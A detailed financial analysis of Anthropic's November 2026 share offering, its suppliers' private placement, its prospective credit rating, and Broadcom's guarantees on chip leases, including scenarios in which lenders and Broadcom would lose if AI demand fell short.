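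Stratechery regards Nvidia's backstop as a price cut in a sense, because Nvidia risks its profits to lower its customers' borrowing costs. The same reasoning applies to Broadcom, whose discount is roughly the average cost of its guarantee. Suppose Anthropic had a 5% chance of defaulting when it owed $59.3 billion, and the racks would then sell for half that amount. Broadcom would pay $13.3 billion if Anthropic defaulted, so the guarantee would cost it about $670 million on average, or roughly 1% of a $63 billion sale. With a 20% chance of default, the cost would be about $2.7 billion, or 4%.

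For Broadcom, a guarantee has advantages over a discount of the same size. The vehicle pays the full price for the equipment, so other customers cannot point to a lower one. Broadcom loses money only if Anthropic defaults and the racks sell badly. But the guarantee could cost Broadcom $43 billion, whereas the cost of a discount is known in advance.

Investors initially reacted favorably. D.A. Davidson upgraded Broadcom's shares to "buy" the day after the announcement and raised its target price from $350 to $400, so Luria evidently thinks the sales are worth the risk. Tan said the deal showed that capital was available for the growth in AI computing and that Broadcom was "uniquely positioned to enable it". The bankers' doubts in the final weeks suggest that the capital was available mainly because Broadcom had agreed to back most of it.

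Broadcom also has less money than Nvidia to cover a loss, which is why Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called its June guarantee a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar financing. On 2 September, Broadcom's chief financial officer told analysts that the company might provide "modest" guarantees, which it viewed as low risk, and management declined to name an overall limit. Less than eight weeks later, Broadcom guaranteed an amount equal to about a year's cash from its operations. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned, according to KSL, that the risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time. By then Broadcom had made two in less than five months, and about half of the equipment in its April agreement with Anthropic still had no outside lender.

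## The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, above its expected range (Anthropic, 2026). It can use the money to pay any bill, including for equipment that no outside lender has agreed to finance. The cash does not depend on a supplier's deliveries or on revenue targets.

### What Anthropic raised

On 17 November, Anthropic still planned to sell about 801 million shares, which would have raised $59.3 billion at $74 a share, the middle of its price range. It then enlarged the offering, and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, used their option to buy another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) reported $91.6 billion from its own sales when the offering closed on 20 November. Of the extra $32.3 billion, about $25.1 billion came from selling more shares and $7.2 billion from the higher price of $83. Dina (2026),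 in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, noted that the offering was larger than SpaceX's earlier in the year.

The underwriters paid 56 cents a share less than the public did. This discount is their fee, and it cost Anthropic about $0.6 billion, or 0.7% of the sale.

| | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales in the offering | 1,103.4 million | $91.6 billion |
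| Underwriters' discount | | −$0.6 billion |
| Anthropic's sales to seven suppliers | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |
| Anthropic's total, before other expenses | 1,416.6 million | $117.0 billion |
| Existing holders' sales | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |

Anthropic also announced a total of $119.5 billion before fees, including $2.0 billion that went to existing shareholders. They supplied about 2% of the shares in the offering and did not sell more when Anthropic enlarged it.

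### How the shares have traded

The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day on the Nasdaq, 17% above the offering price. They fell more than 9% the next day as investors sold AI stocks generally. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) reported concern that the company was valued at roughly 40 times its annual sales. The multiple is much lower on current revenue. At $83 each, the shares outstanding were worth about 16 times annualized third-quarter revenue.

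By 25 November, the shares had closed below $83. They then rose for six straight sessions to $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares.

The next morning, the price reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026). AI stocks were falling again, this time partly because of media reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

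Some of this volatility may come from the small number of shares available to trade. The offering made up only 8.4% of the shares outstanding, and lock-up agreements keep most of the rest off the market. Many of those agreements could last until mid-May 2027. If large holders then sell, the price could fall without any change in Anthropic's business.

None of this affects the $117 billion that Anthropic has already received. The share price matters for the next sale.

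### The suppliers' $26 billion

Seven companies that Anthropic depends on for chips and cloud services also bought shares at $83 in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. All seven received non-voting Class N stock.

| Buyer | Investment | Shares | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | TPUs and cloud services |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | AI chips |
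| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | TPU equipment |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud services |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Chip manufacturing, through TSMC |

Each company had promised a fixed sum, so Anthropic sold fewer shares at a higher price. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the same $26.0 billion would have bought 38.1 million more shares at $74. Anthropic also paid no underwriting fee on these sales.

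Much of the money came from investors acting on earlier agreements. Google was using its option to buy at the offering price. AMD had agreed in July to supply up to two gigawatts of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia also makes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD also promised in that agreement to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Its November purchase counts toward that promise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026), which leaves up to about $2.5 billion for AMD to invest.

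Within weeks of making that promise, AMD borrowed $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). If AMD used some of that money to buy the Anthropic shares, it took on debt to give cash to a customer that never has to repay it.

Nvidia's purchase probably fulfilled an earlier agreement too. In its report for the quarter ending in October 2025, Nvidia disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that the November purchase completed that investment. On 17 November, Nvidia reported $20 billion of commitments to buy stakes in companies, but didn't specify whether the Anthropic purchase was among them. Its full quarterly report might have settled the question, but Nvidia was expected to miss the 4 December filing deadline.

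If that inference is right, at least $22.5 billion of the $26.0 billion came from companies that had already agreed to invest or held an option to do so. The placement therefore brought Anthropic cash sooner but added little new support.

The suppliers' willingness to pay $83 a share is also weaker evidence of the shares' value than the public's willingness to pay it, because the suppliers benefit from Anthropic's spending too. Broadcom's $1 billion investment is less than 1% of the rent Anthropic owes on its TPU lease, and Microsoft's investment is about 2% of the minimum Anthropic must pay Microsoft for cloud services. Either company could lose its whole investment and still gain overall if the money helped to keep Anthropic as a customer.

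Public investors provided 78% of what Anthropic raised. The offering did not depend on the placement, so Anthropic would have received the public investors' money even if every supplier had withdrawn from the placement.

The suppliers did not sign lock-up agreements, but their shares are restricted securities, which US rules generally bar holders from reselling to the public for at least six months.

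### Why the company was worth $1.10 trillion or $1.51 trillion

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Anthropic's shares can be counted in several ways, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the company's final prospectus.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, without those in the Public Benefit Fund | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion |
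| Outstanding | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| Outstanding, with the underwriters' option | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Outstanding, plus those Anthropic may have to issue | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion |

Anthropic contributed 847 million shares to the Public Benefit Fund, and an Anthropic subsidiary holds them. The shares exist legally, but accountants leave them out of the share count because a company cannot own part of itself.

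The largest count adds 4.92 billion shares. Amazon's unconverted notes account for 1.55 billion of these. Most of the other 3.37 billion are probably for employees, who hold stock awards they have not yet earned and options to buy shares. The count also includes shares Anthropic owes under its donation-matching program and shares held back from acquisitions.

For options, the count uses the treasury method, which assumes that the company spends the money employees pay for their shares on buying back other shares. Suppose an employee can buy 100 shares at $20 each. The $2,000 would buy back about 24 shares at $83, so the count would rise by 76. At $121, it would buy back only about 17 shares, and the count would rise by 83. The number of shares therefore increases somewhat with the price.

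News reports at the time of the offering used the larger value. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion. MarketWatch's figure of $1.58 trillion on 3 December implies only about 13 billion shares. Comparing the two figures would therefore suggest that Anthropic's value had risen 5%, when its share price had risen 46%.

Listed companies are usually compared on the smaller value, but the larger one gives investors a better idea of how much of Anthropic they will eventually own. Someone with 1% of the 13.22 billion shares would have about 0.73% once Anthropic had issued the rest of the shares in the larger count. Some employees will leave before they earn their awards, which would reduce the dilution. But the larger count excludes shares from the notes that Amazon, Google and Broadcom have agreed to buy and Anthropic has yet to issue. At $83 a share,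 $67 billion of such notes would convert into another 807 million shares.

### How much of the compute bill the money covers

Anthropic's $117.0 billion is far more than it owes for compute in the coming year but a small part of the total it owes. The last column adds the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September.

| Compute commitments due | Amount | Covered by the share sale | Covered with September's cash |
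|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 165% | 352% |
| By the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 26% | 55% |
| In all | $900.9 billion | 13% | 28% |

How long the cash lasts depends on how far revenue falls short of costs. One scenario assumes that revenue stays at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, that Anthropic spends exactly what it has committed to on compute, and that its other costs, excluding the donation charges, stay at about $23 billion a year.

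Without growth, Anthropic would spend about $25 billion more than it earned in the first year. The gap would then widen to about $72 billion a year as the average compute bill rose to $117 billion. The money from the share sale would keep Anthropic from running out of cash until late 2030, roughly a year and a half later than the spring of 2029, when it would run out without the sale.

That gives Anthropic a long time to find new customers or renegotiate contracts. The money would not cover the roughly $449 billion of commitments due after 2030, and Anthropic will need much higher revenue or more outside funding to meet those.

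### Selling shares compared with borrowing

Borrowing $117 billion would have used much more of Anthropic's cash than selling shares. At 6.6% interest, the estimated average for the October chip lease, repaying the loan over five years would have taken $6.9 billion a quarter, or 41% of third-quarter revenue, and the interest would have totaled about $21 billion. Shareholders receive no such payments, and if Anthropic's business shrinks, they lose money but cannot force it to repay them.

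They also keep the gains if the business does well. The 1.42 billion shares that Anthropic sold in November were worth $171.5 billion at the closing price on 3 December, $53.9 billion more than the buyers had paid. On paper, Anthropic's earlier shareholders had given up that gain in about two weeks, and it was more than twice the interest on the five-year loan. If the shares had fallen to $40, the buyers would have had a loss instead, and the earlier shareholders would have given up no gain.

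The new shares make up 10.6% of all shares outstanding. The price was 41% higher than in the funding round of May and June, which reduced the dilution. Raising another $117 billion could dilute existing shareholders much more or somewhat less, depending on the share price.

| Share price | New shares needed | New investors' part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | 0.97 billion | 6.7% |
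| $83 (offering price) | 1.41 billion | 9.5% |
| $41.50 (half the offering price) | 2.82 billion | 17.4% |
| $20 | 5.85 billion | 30.4% |

Anthropic could go on to sell a large part of its economic value without the founders losing control. A company that they own holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. Investors might pay less for shares with so little influence, though demand in November gives no sign that this was a serious obstacle.

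Timing is the greater difficulty, because Anthropic would most need to sell shares if its revenue fell behind its compute bill, and by then the share price would probably already have fallen. It could also lose the chance to sell at a good price because of events outside its control, such as a competitor's weak revenue, which helped to drive down AI stocks on 4 December. Because Anthropic sold more shares than planned while demand was strong, it can wait longer before it has to accept a poor price.

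## Anthropic's credit rating and its access to investment-grade debt

As of June 2026, Anthropic had never sold a corporate bond. Bonds would let it borrow without a supplier's guarantee, but how much it could raise and at what interest rate would depend largely on its credit rating. Shao reported that analysts said Anthropic "won't be able to tap investment-grade funding for long."

This could mean that Anthropic will not earn an investment-grade rating itself, or that partners with better credit will stop backing its financing. The second reading fits the words "for long" better, because Anthropic has so far reached investment-grade lenders only through those partners. In the June and October chip leases, Broadcom backs about $73.5 billion of senior debt. Up to $24 billion of other funding depends on Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips.

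Good results can improve Anthropic's own rating, but they would not let Broadcom guarantee more of Anthropic's debt. Faster growth would require more of those guarantees.

### KBRA's rating of June 2026

In June, KBRA, a smaller competitor of the three main rating agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch), rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. KBRA describes debt in the BB range as low quality with a moderate risk of loss, according to EconoTimes. The rating applied to the junior notes in the June chip lease, whose buyers had no guarantee from Broadcom. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports that the rating became public only in October, when the Financial Times obtained the documents.

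Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income, its annualized revenue for the first quarter and a forecast for the second. It did not supply free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases) or EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), so KBRA had to estimate both. Lenders use free cash flow to judge whether a company can repay its debts, and EBITDA to judge whether those debts are too large for the business.

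KBRA also used a risk score instead of its full financial model. A full model typically projects a company's income and payments year by year and tests whether the company could still make those payments if business went badly. A score can reflect the balance of a company's strengths and weaknesses, but it is less useful for identifying when cash might run short. That is a serious limitation in Anthropic's case because its compute bill rises steeply after the first year.

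The detailed terms of Broadcom's notes were missing too, although these could add more debt than the whole June financing.

KBRA did not have Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, which beat the company's $10.9 billion forecast by more than $0.5 billion and would have helped its rating. KBRA also lacked information about contracts Anthropic signed or amended after June, which would have hurt the rating because they added roughly $245 billion to the company's commitments.

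In October, KBRA gave the same grade, BB+, to the junior debt in the $63 billion chip lease. 董 reports that KBRA changed the outlook from stable to positive, which means it was more likely to raise the rating than to lower it. Morningstar DBRS, another of the smaller agencies, rated the same debt BB, one step lower. Since two agencies arrived at similar grades, the June rating was probably not due only to poor information.

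### What the banks, Blackstone and bond investors expect

The three main rating agencies will have more influence on what Anthropic pays to borrow. Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in early September, banks advising the two companies were pressing the agencies to give them investment-grade ratings soon after their IPOs. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* names the banks as Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs.

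The lobbying shows that the banks wanted an investment-grade rating, but it isn't evidence of what the agencies thought. Banks earn fees when they sell a client's bonds, and such a rating would let them sell more. Morgan Stanley had a further interest in Anthropic's credit because it had advised Broadcom on the June lease while lending money to some of the investors in it (张, *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*).

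For months, Blackstone told its investment partners that Anthropic would probably have an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. At the end of October, after the main rating agencies gave some guidance, it told investors in the October lease that a rating in the BB range or above was more likely. "Or above" leaves room for investment grade, but Radiocor's *Anthropic*, an Italian news agency report, describes the expected rating as high junk.

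EconoTimes' *FT* (2026) points out that this was neither a rating decision nor a public announcement by Blackstone. But Blackstone still had to find other investors for about half of the October lease's junior debt, which gave it a strong reason to be optimistic. Lowering those investors' expectations made the debt harder to sell, so the agencies' guidance was probably fairly clear.

The news came out on 30 October, when the Nasdaq-100 fell 3.5%. Technology stocks had already dropped sharply after results from Amazon and Intel. Kevin Paffrath, who runs a finance channel on YouTube, called the news the trigger for the day's accelerating losses, but there is no way to tell how much of the fall was due to Anthropic.

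Bond investors still expected Anthropic to receive a junk rating after it raised $117 billion by selling shares. On 23 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers of large bond funds were predicting a grade in the BB range, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). None of the three main agencies had published a rating by then.

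The table lists the known ratings beside those of SpaceX, the closest recent comparison. Baa1 on Moody's scale is equivalent to BBB+.

| Grade | Category | Company or debt |
|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | Investment grade | SpaceX (S&P and Moody's) |
| BBB | Investment grade | SpaceX (Fitch) |
| BBB- | Investment grade | |
| BB+ | High yield | Anthropic in June and its October junior debt (KBRA) |
| BB | High yield | Anthropic's October junior debt (Morningstar DBRS) |

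### The case for an investment-grade rating

The banks accept that AI technology changes quickly and that Anthropic spends enormous sums on it. But they argue that the company's revenue growth, cash reserves and strong demand outweigh these risks, 董 reports.

Anthropic's cash is the strongest part of that argument. The proceeds of the share sale and the cash it held in September total about $249 billion, three and a half times the compute payments due in the following year. Few companies of any rating could cover so much of their future spending with cash on hand.

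Anthropic also had no debt on its balance sheet at the end of June, according to 许. 许 must mean ordinary loans and bonds, because Amazon's convertible notes were still outstanding. Those notes matter little to other lenders, since Amazon will almost certainly take shares instead of cash.

SpaceX offers a precedent, since all three main agencies rated it investment grade although it was losing money. It raised $86 billion in its IPO in June 2026 and sought another $20 billion from bond investors ten days later. GlobalCapital noted that SpaceX had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities. Anthropic has more than twice as much cash and has reported two consecutive quarters of adjusted profit.

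The timing of Anthropic's payments also helps. Its commitments run to 2045, as Radar Digital pointed out. If payments rise to their later average in the second year, only about $190 billion falls due in the first two years. Anthropic could pay all of that from its cash, provided its sales covered its other costs. Craig Manchuck of the investment firm Osterweis Capital Management overstated the pace when he asked how anyone could set the right price for a company that had committed to spending $900 billion "over the next two years".

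### The case against

Credit ratings cover more than the next two years, and Anthropic will eventually have to pay its suppliers from revenue. Its free cash flow was about $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or $7 billion a year at that rate, while its annual compute bill will rise by about $46 billion after the first year. Anthropic has warned investors to expect "a significant use of net cash" for the foreseeable future, because it pays for infrastructure before the new capacity produces revenue.

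Anthropic is also now firmly committed to more of that bill. In the final prospectus, it classed $186.2 billion of its commitments as conditional or open to termination, down from $213.8 billion at the start of November. Its firm commitments grew from $681.6 billion to $714.7 billion in under three weeks, while the total hardly changed.

Paffrath estimated the burden in years of profit. He subtracted $231 billion of available cash from $800 billion of commitments, leaving $569 billion. Assuming annual revenue of $80 billion and a net profit margin of 40%, or $32 billion of profit a year, he concluded that Anthropic had pledged about 17 years of profit.

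This calculation counts the compute bill twice, because profit is what remains after Anthropic has paid its operating costs, including compute. Paffrath also assumes constant revenue, which is too pessimistic for a company buying compute to grow, and a 40% margin, which is far too generous at present. His figure is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay. He was optimistic about the company and thought the fall in share prices was a chance to buy.

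Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15% in the third quarter. If its costs stayed the same, a 15% drop in revenue would eliminate the adjusted profit. Anthropic's fixed minimum payments increase that risk.

Some customers may already be cutting back. Wallstreetcn reported in October that Meta and Microsoft were trying to reduce their employees' reliance on Claude, with the number of users inside Meta down by half and Microsoft's budget down by a third. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI offer cheaper models. Anthropic's total revenue still grew by 47% that quarter, so the losses have been small compared with new business. But the company is only five years old, and rating agencies have never seen how its revenue holds up in a recession or a price war.

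SpaceX is less exposed to such a change because it also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. But Anthropic is a major customer of SpaceXAI, so buyers of SpaceX's investment-grade bonds depend in part on a company that other investors expect to be rated junk.

Anthropic's high stock-market value gives lenders some reassurance, because the company could sell more shares, but GlobalCapital emphasized that a company needs cash to repay debt. A high market value also doesn't guarantee an investment-grade rating. S&P still rated Tesla BB+ when its market value passed $1 trillion in October 2021, and waited another year before raising it to investment grade.

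The agencies also have their reputations to protect, having given high ratings to securities backed by poor-quality mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. GlobalCapital expects them to face pressure to judge AI companies by new measures instead of free cash flow and debt ratios. It warns that no one would thank them for refusing Anthropic an investment-grade rating, but many would blame them if they granted one and the company later failed.

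A first rating of BB+ or BB therefore looks more likely than BBB-. Anthropic's cash makes a default unlikely in the next few years, but an agency would have to count on several years of rapid growth to be as confident about the 2030s. It could start at BB+ and raise the rating once Anthropic had paid the larger bills from revenue.

### How agencies count leases and purchase commitments

Rating agencies will not treat Anthropic as debt-free just because it has no bonds. They commonly count lease liabilities as debt, because a company can fail if it stops paying rent, as it can if it stops paying interest. How they count leases varies by agency and industry.

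Analysts then compare the adjusted debt with annual earnings. They add rent back to earnings so that it isn't counted as both a debt and a cost. S&P generally considers a company highly leveraged when its debt is more than five times its EBITDA.

The answer depends heavily on growth, as the June and October chip leases show. Together they could add about $93 billion in lease liabilities and about $23 billion in annual rent. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion at an annual rate. The table uses that profit plus any extra revenue from the new chips as a rough measure of earnings before rent, ignoring other operating costs.

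| Extra annual revenue from the new chips | Earnings before rent | Lease debt compared with earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 9.3 times |
| $11.5 billion, half the rent | $21.5 billion | 4.3 times |
| $23 billion, all the rent | $33 billion | 2.8 times |

Anthropic's lease debt would be moderate by S&P's standard if the chips earned enough to cover their rent, but far above the five-times level if they earned nothing. A rating agency therefore has to estimate how quickly Anthropic can sell the new capacity before it can judge how indebted the company is.

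S&P often subtracts spare cash from debt, and $249 billion of cash would offset all $93 billion of debt. But Anthropic needs much of that cash for other bills, so a rating agency might not treat it as spare for long.

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are harder to classify. They are mostly owed under service contracts, which usually do not count as debt until the supplier has provided the service. Rating agencies can still include the payments in their cash forecasts. Two companies with the same fixed bills could therefore report very different amounts of debt if one leased chips and the other bought cloud services.

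Finding all the obligations also takes work. Cape Fear Advisors found a multi-year contract, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave had announced it in a press release but not in its securities filings. An agency working with Anthropic can ask for such contracts directly, but KBRA's experience in June shows that it may not receive everything.

### What a high-yield rating would change

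A rating of BB+ or lower would shut Anthropic out of much of the investment-grade corporate bond market, which Radar Digital puts at $8.6 trillion. The US high-yield bond market has been worth around $1.5 trillion in recent years, less than a fifth of that.

Some insurers and pension funds could still buy the debt, because they are allowed to hold a limited amount of junk debt. But US regulators make insurers set aside more capital against BB debt than against BBB debt, which reduces their profit on it.

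The high-yield market's smaller size would be a problem for a borrower as large as Anthropic. Bonds worth $100 billion would be just over 1% of the investment-grade market but nearly 7% of the high-yield market. Fund managers avoid holding so much of one company's debt, and a widely used high-yield index limits each borrower to 2%. Two percent of a $1.5 trillion market is $30 billion, or about three months of Anthropic's average compute bill after the first year.

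An investment-grade rating would not guarantee easy borrowing either. Morgan Stanley forecast that AI financing in US capital markets would pass $1 trillion by 2028, according to 张. Investors who already held a lot of debt from other AI companies might want a higher interest rate from Anthropic even if it were rated BBB.

The interest rate on the junior debt in the chip leases shows what investors charge for relying on Anthropic. Investors accepted 8.5% in June, but Blackstone's funds were to receive more than 10% in October. KBRA's opinion of Anthropic had improved slightly in the meantime, so the rating does not explain the increase. Interest rates had risen generally, and the October lease needed about four times as much junior debt.

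At 10% interest, the October junior debt would cost about $290 million more in its first full year than at June's rate. Over five years, the higher rate would add roughly $0.8 billion to the estimated $74.5 billion of rent. Anthropic could afford this. The rating matters more for finding enough lenders, because a lower rating from a main agency could reduce the number of buyers. Wallstreetcn reported on 6 October that the junior debt would not be sold until after the IPO.

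Certain guarantees and restrictions in Anthropic's bank credit line may end if at least two of the three main rating agencies rate the company investment grade and other conditions are met. An upgrade from KBRA would not count toward the two. A BB rating would leave the current terms in place and would not by itself stop Anthropic from borrowing the $14.8 billion available.

Some landlords and developers may also want support from another company, as with TeraWulf's data center lease in Kentucky. An investment-grade rating might let Anthropic sign such leases without outside help, so it would not have to offer a partner anything in return.

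None of this would leave Anthropic short of money immediately. After the share sale, it can put off a large bond issue, and it can wait to request a rating until it needs one. Its published accounts should also make borrowing easier. According to 张, some investors who considered the June lease could not see Anthropic's financial data in advance. Others declined because the vehicle would draw the money in stages, which lowered their return.

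### How long partners can lend their credit

Broadcom's rating is in the A range, several steps above the investment-grade threshold, so it is unlikely to lose investment-grade status soon. But guarantees weaken its finances somewhat. After the June lease, S&P judged the effect on Broadcom's credit to be mildly negative. Broadcom then had $65 billion of its own debt.

The October guarantee was about 50% larger than the June one. The maximum payments under the two total $72 billion, more than Broadcom's own debt in May. A rating agency would probably count much less than that maximum when assessing Broadcom's credit, but another two or three guarantees of this size could have more than a mild effect on it.

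Broadcom's existing guarantees will shrink slowly. If payments are equal, Anthropic would pay off a little over a third of a lease in two years, which would free about $10 billion of the June guarantee. That would be enough to support only a small part of another large lease.

Anthropic will probably need more than that. About $62 billion of equipment in the April capacity agreement still has no outside lender. The figure may be closer to $84 billion, because 董 reports that the October financing covers only 1.5 of the agreement's 3.5 gigawatts. If Broadcom backed $62 billion of equipment in the same proportion as in October, its maximum exposure would rise by $43 billion.

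Broadcom's willingness to back such debt has changed before. In March 2026, Hock Tan was still wary of putting the company's balance sheet behind it, according to a person who had spoken to Broadcom executives. By June, competition from Nvidia had helped change his mind.

Google has more capacity to help, since it has large businesses outside AI. It already supports the data center leases, and it could presumably back chip leases too. But Google also needs money for its own data centers, and its parent, Alphabet, recently set out to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Amazon is under similar pressure. Its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over 12 months, and it sold C$14 billion of bonds in Canada, a record for that market. Both companies can still raise very large sums, so their support for Anthropic is limited more by their willingness to use their credit for it than by the amount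 of credit they have.

The partners' support is therefore more likely to shrink gradually than to stop suddenly. It has already started to shrink, as Broadcom backed about 85% of the money in June and 69% in October. If Broadcom backed only half of the next $62 billion, with senior debt at 5.75% and junior debt at 10%, the average interest rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher than with October's proportions. That would add about $1.4 billion to five years of rent.

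Anthropic could probably pay that, but it would have more trouble finding lenders willing to provide $31 billion on its credit alone, given that Blackstone had committed only $9 billion of the $19.5 billion needed in October.

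## Who would lose if demand for AI fell short

These arrangements all assume that customers will buy much more AI than they do now. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, doubts that they will. He cites a study in which the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% in the summer of 2025 to 33% a year later. He also argues that developers with near-identical models cannot raise prices to make up for weak demand. Anthropic's sales don't support him so far, since its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over roughly the same period. But Anthropic has ordered compute for further growth, so it would be in trouble even if its sales only stopped rising.

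### Anthropic runs short of money

If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, and compute payments and other costs followed the no-growth path described for the share sale, Anthropic would still have about $206 billion at the end of 2027. By the end of 2029 it would have about $62 billion, with about $566 billion of commitments remaining. That would not cover the $72 billion shortfall it would face in 2030. If new investors did not provide more money, Anthropic would stop paying rent on its chips and file for bankruptcy.

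Anthropic would probably try to cut its computing bill first. It can leave its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice, and doing so a year early would save about $37 billion. That would delay the default by about six months, and SpaceX would be the first supplier to lose.

Bankruptcy would not necessarily close Anthropic. US law lets a bankrupt tenant give up the leases it doesn't need and keep the others, as long as it pays what it owes on those it keeps. After $23 billion of other costs, Anthropic would have $45 billion a year for compute, or 38% of its average bill. Suppliers would have to offer lower prices or risk losing Anthropic as a customer. Shareholders would be paid last and could lose everything.

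### What the lenders would lose

Anthropic might keep some of its leased TPUs, since it would still have customers to serve. The table shows the worse case for lenders, in which Anthropic gives up both the June and October leases at the end of 2029. The assumptions are that Anthropic has by then paid two and a half years of rent on the June racks and two years on the October racks, the racks have lost half their value each year, and the vehicles repay senior and junior debt at the same pace.

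| | June lease | October lease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic still owes | $18.5 billion | $40.3 billion | $58.8 billion |
| The racks sell for | $6.2 billion | $15.8 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Broadcom pays | $9.9 billion | $13.4 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Junior lenders lose | $2.4 billion | $11.1 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Senior lenders lose | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The junior lenders would lose everything they were still owed. Blackstone's funds would lose about $5.8 billion of the $9 billion they had lent for the October lease. They would already have collected the rest, plus two years of interest at more than 10%.

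Without Broadcom's $23.3 billion, the senior lenders would lose about half of what they were owed.

Insurers such as Apollo's Athene hold senior notes, so Broadcom's promise protects them. Pension funds and insurers that invest in private credit funds could also bear some of the junior losses. Losing all $13.5 billion would not endanger them as a group, because they manage many trillions of dollars. They would probably lose more on their shares in Anthropic and its suppliers, which no one has guaranteed.

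### Broadcom's total exposure

Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic takes several forms. The sales figure is Mizuho's estimate, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

| | Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| June guarantee | $29 billion | The most Broadcom could pay, if the racks were worthless |
| October guarantee | $43 billion | The most Broadcom could pay, if the racks were worthless |
| Notes in place of rent | $42 billion, plus interest | Rent that Anthropic may defer |
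| Shares | about $1.5 billion at the 3 December price | Stock that Broadcom bought for $1 billion |
| Sales to Anthropic in 2027 | $42 billion | Revenue, not money at risk |

The two guarantees cover different racks, so together they come to at most $72 billion. The notes do not overlap with the guarantees, because the notes cover rent on equipment that Broadcom itself leases to Anthropic, while the guarantees cover equipment that the vehicles own. Adding the notes and the shares brings the total to about $115 billion.

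Broadcom's sales overlap with its guarantees because its revenue from Anthropic's capacity includes chips that it sells to the vehicles for cash. If Broadcom had to pay on a guarantee, it would be giving back part of that money. Adding the $42 billion of sales to the $72 billion of guarantees would therefore count some of the same chips twice. Only lost future sales would be a separate cost.

The total also could not reach the $115 billion maximum in practice, because the guarantees shrink while the notes accumulate. If the October vehicle owns half the equipment in the April agreement, Anthropic will owe Broadcom about $12.5 billion a year in rent on the other half, and would need more than three years to use up the $42 billion. The next table assumes that Anthropic pays all of this rent in notes from the start of 2028 and that the racks are worthless. It excludes interest.

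| | 2028 | End of 2029 | Spring 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | $72 billion | $45 billion | $24 billion |
| Notes | just beginning | $25 billion | $42 billion |
| Total | about $72 billion | $70 billion | $66 billion |

If Anthropic used the notes heavily, Broadcom's exposure would hardly fall for three years. Interest at 9% would offset most of the remaining decline. If Anthropic paid in cash instead, the exposure would fall by two-thirds.

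Anthropic is unlikely to default at the 2028 peak, because even without growth it would have between $134 billion and $206 billion that year. But if Broadcom guarantees more leases before then, the peak will be higher and come later.

Broadcom could afford the loss in the 2029 scenario. Its free cash flow was a record $10.3 billion in the quarter that ended in early May 2026, according to VectorShift, a software company that summarizes earnings calls. At that rate, Broadcom would generate enough cash to cover the $23.3 billion in about seven months and the $72 billion maximum in 21 months.

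Losing Anthropic as a customer could cost Broadcom more than paying out on the guarantees. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double from about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year to $230 billion in 2028, according to 财联社's *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (2026). Its chip business recently earned an operating margin of 62%. At that margin, the $42 billion of sales to Anthropic would bring in $26 billion of profit. The true margin on complete racks is probably lower, but Broadcom would lose the profit every year, whereas it would pay on the guarantees only once.

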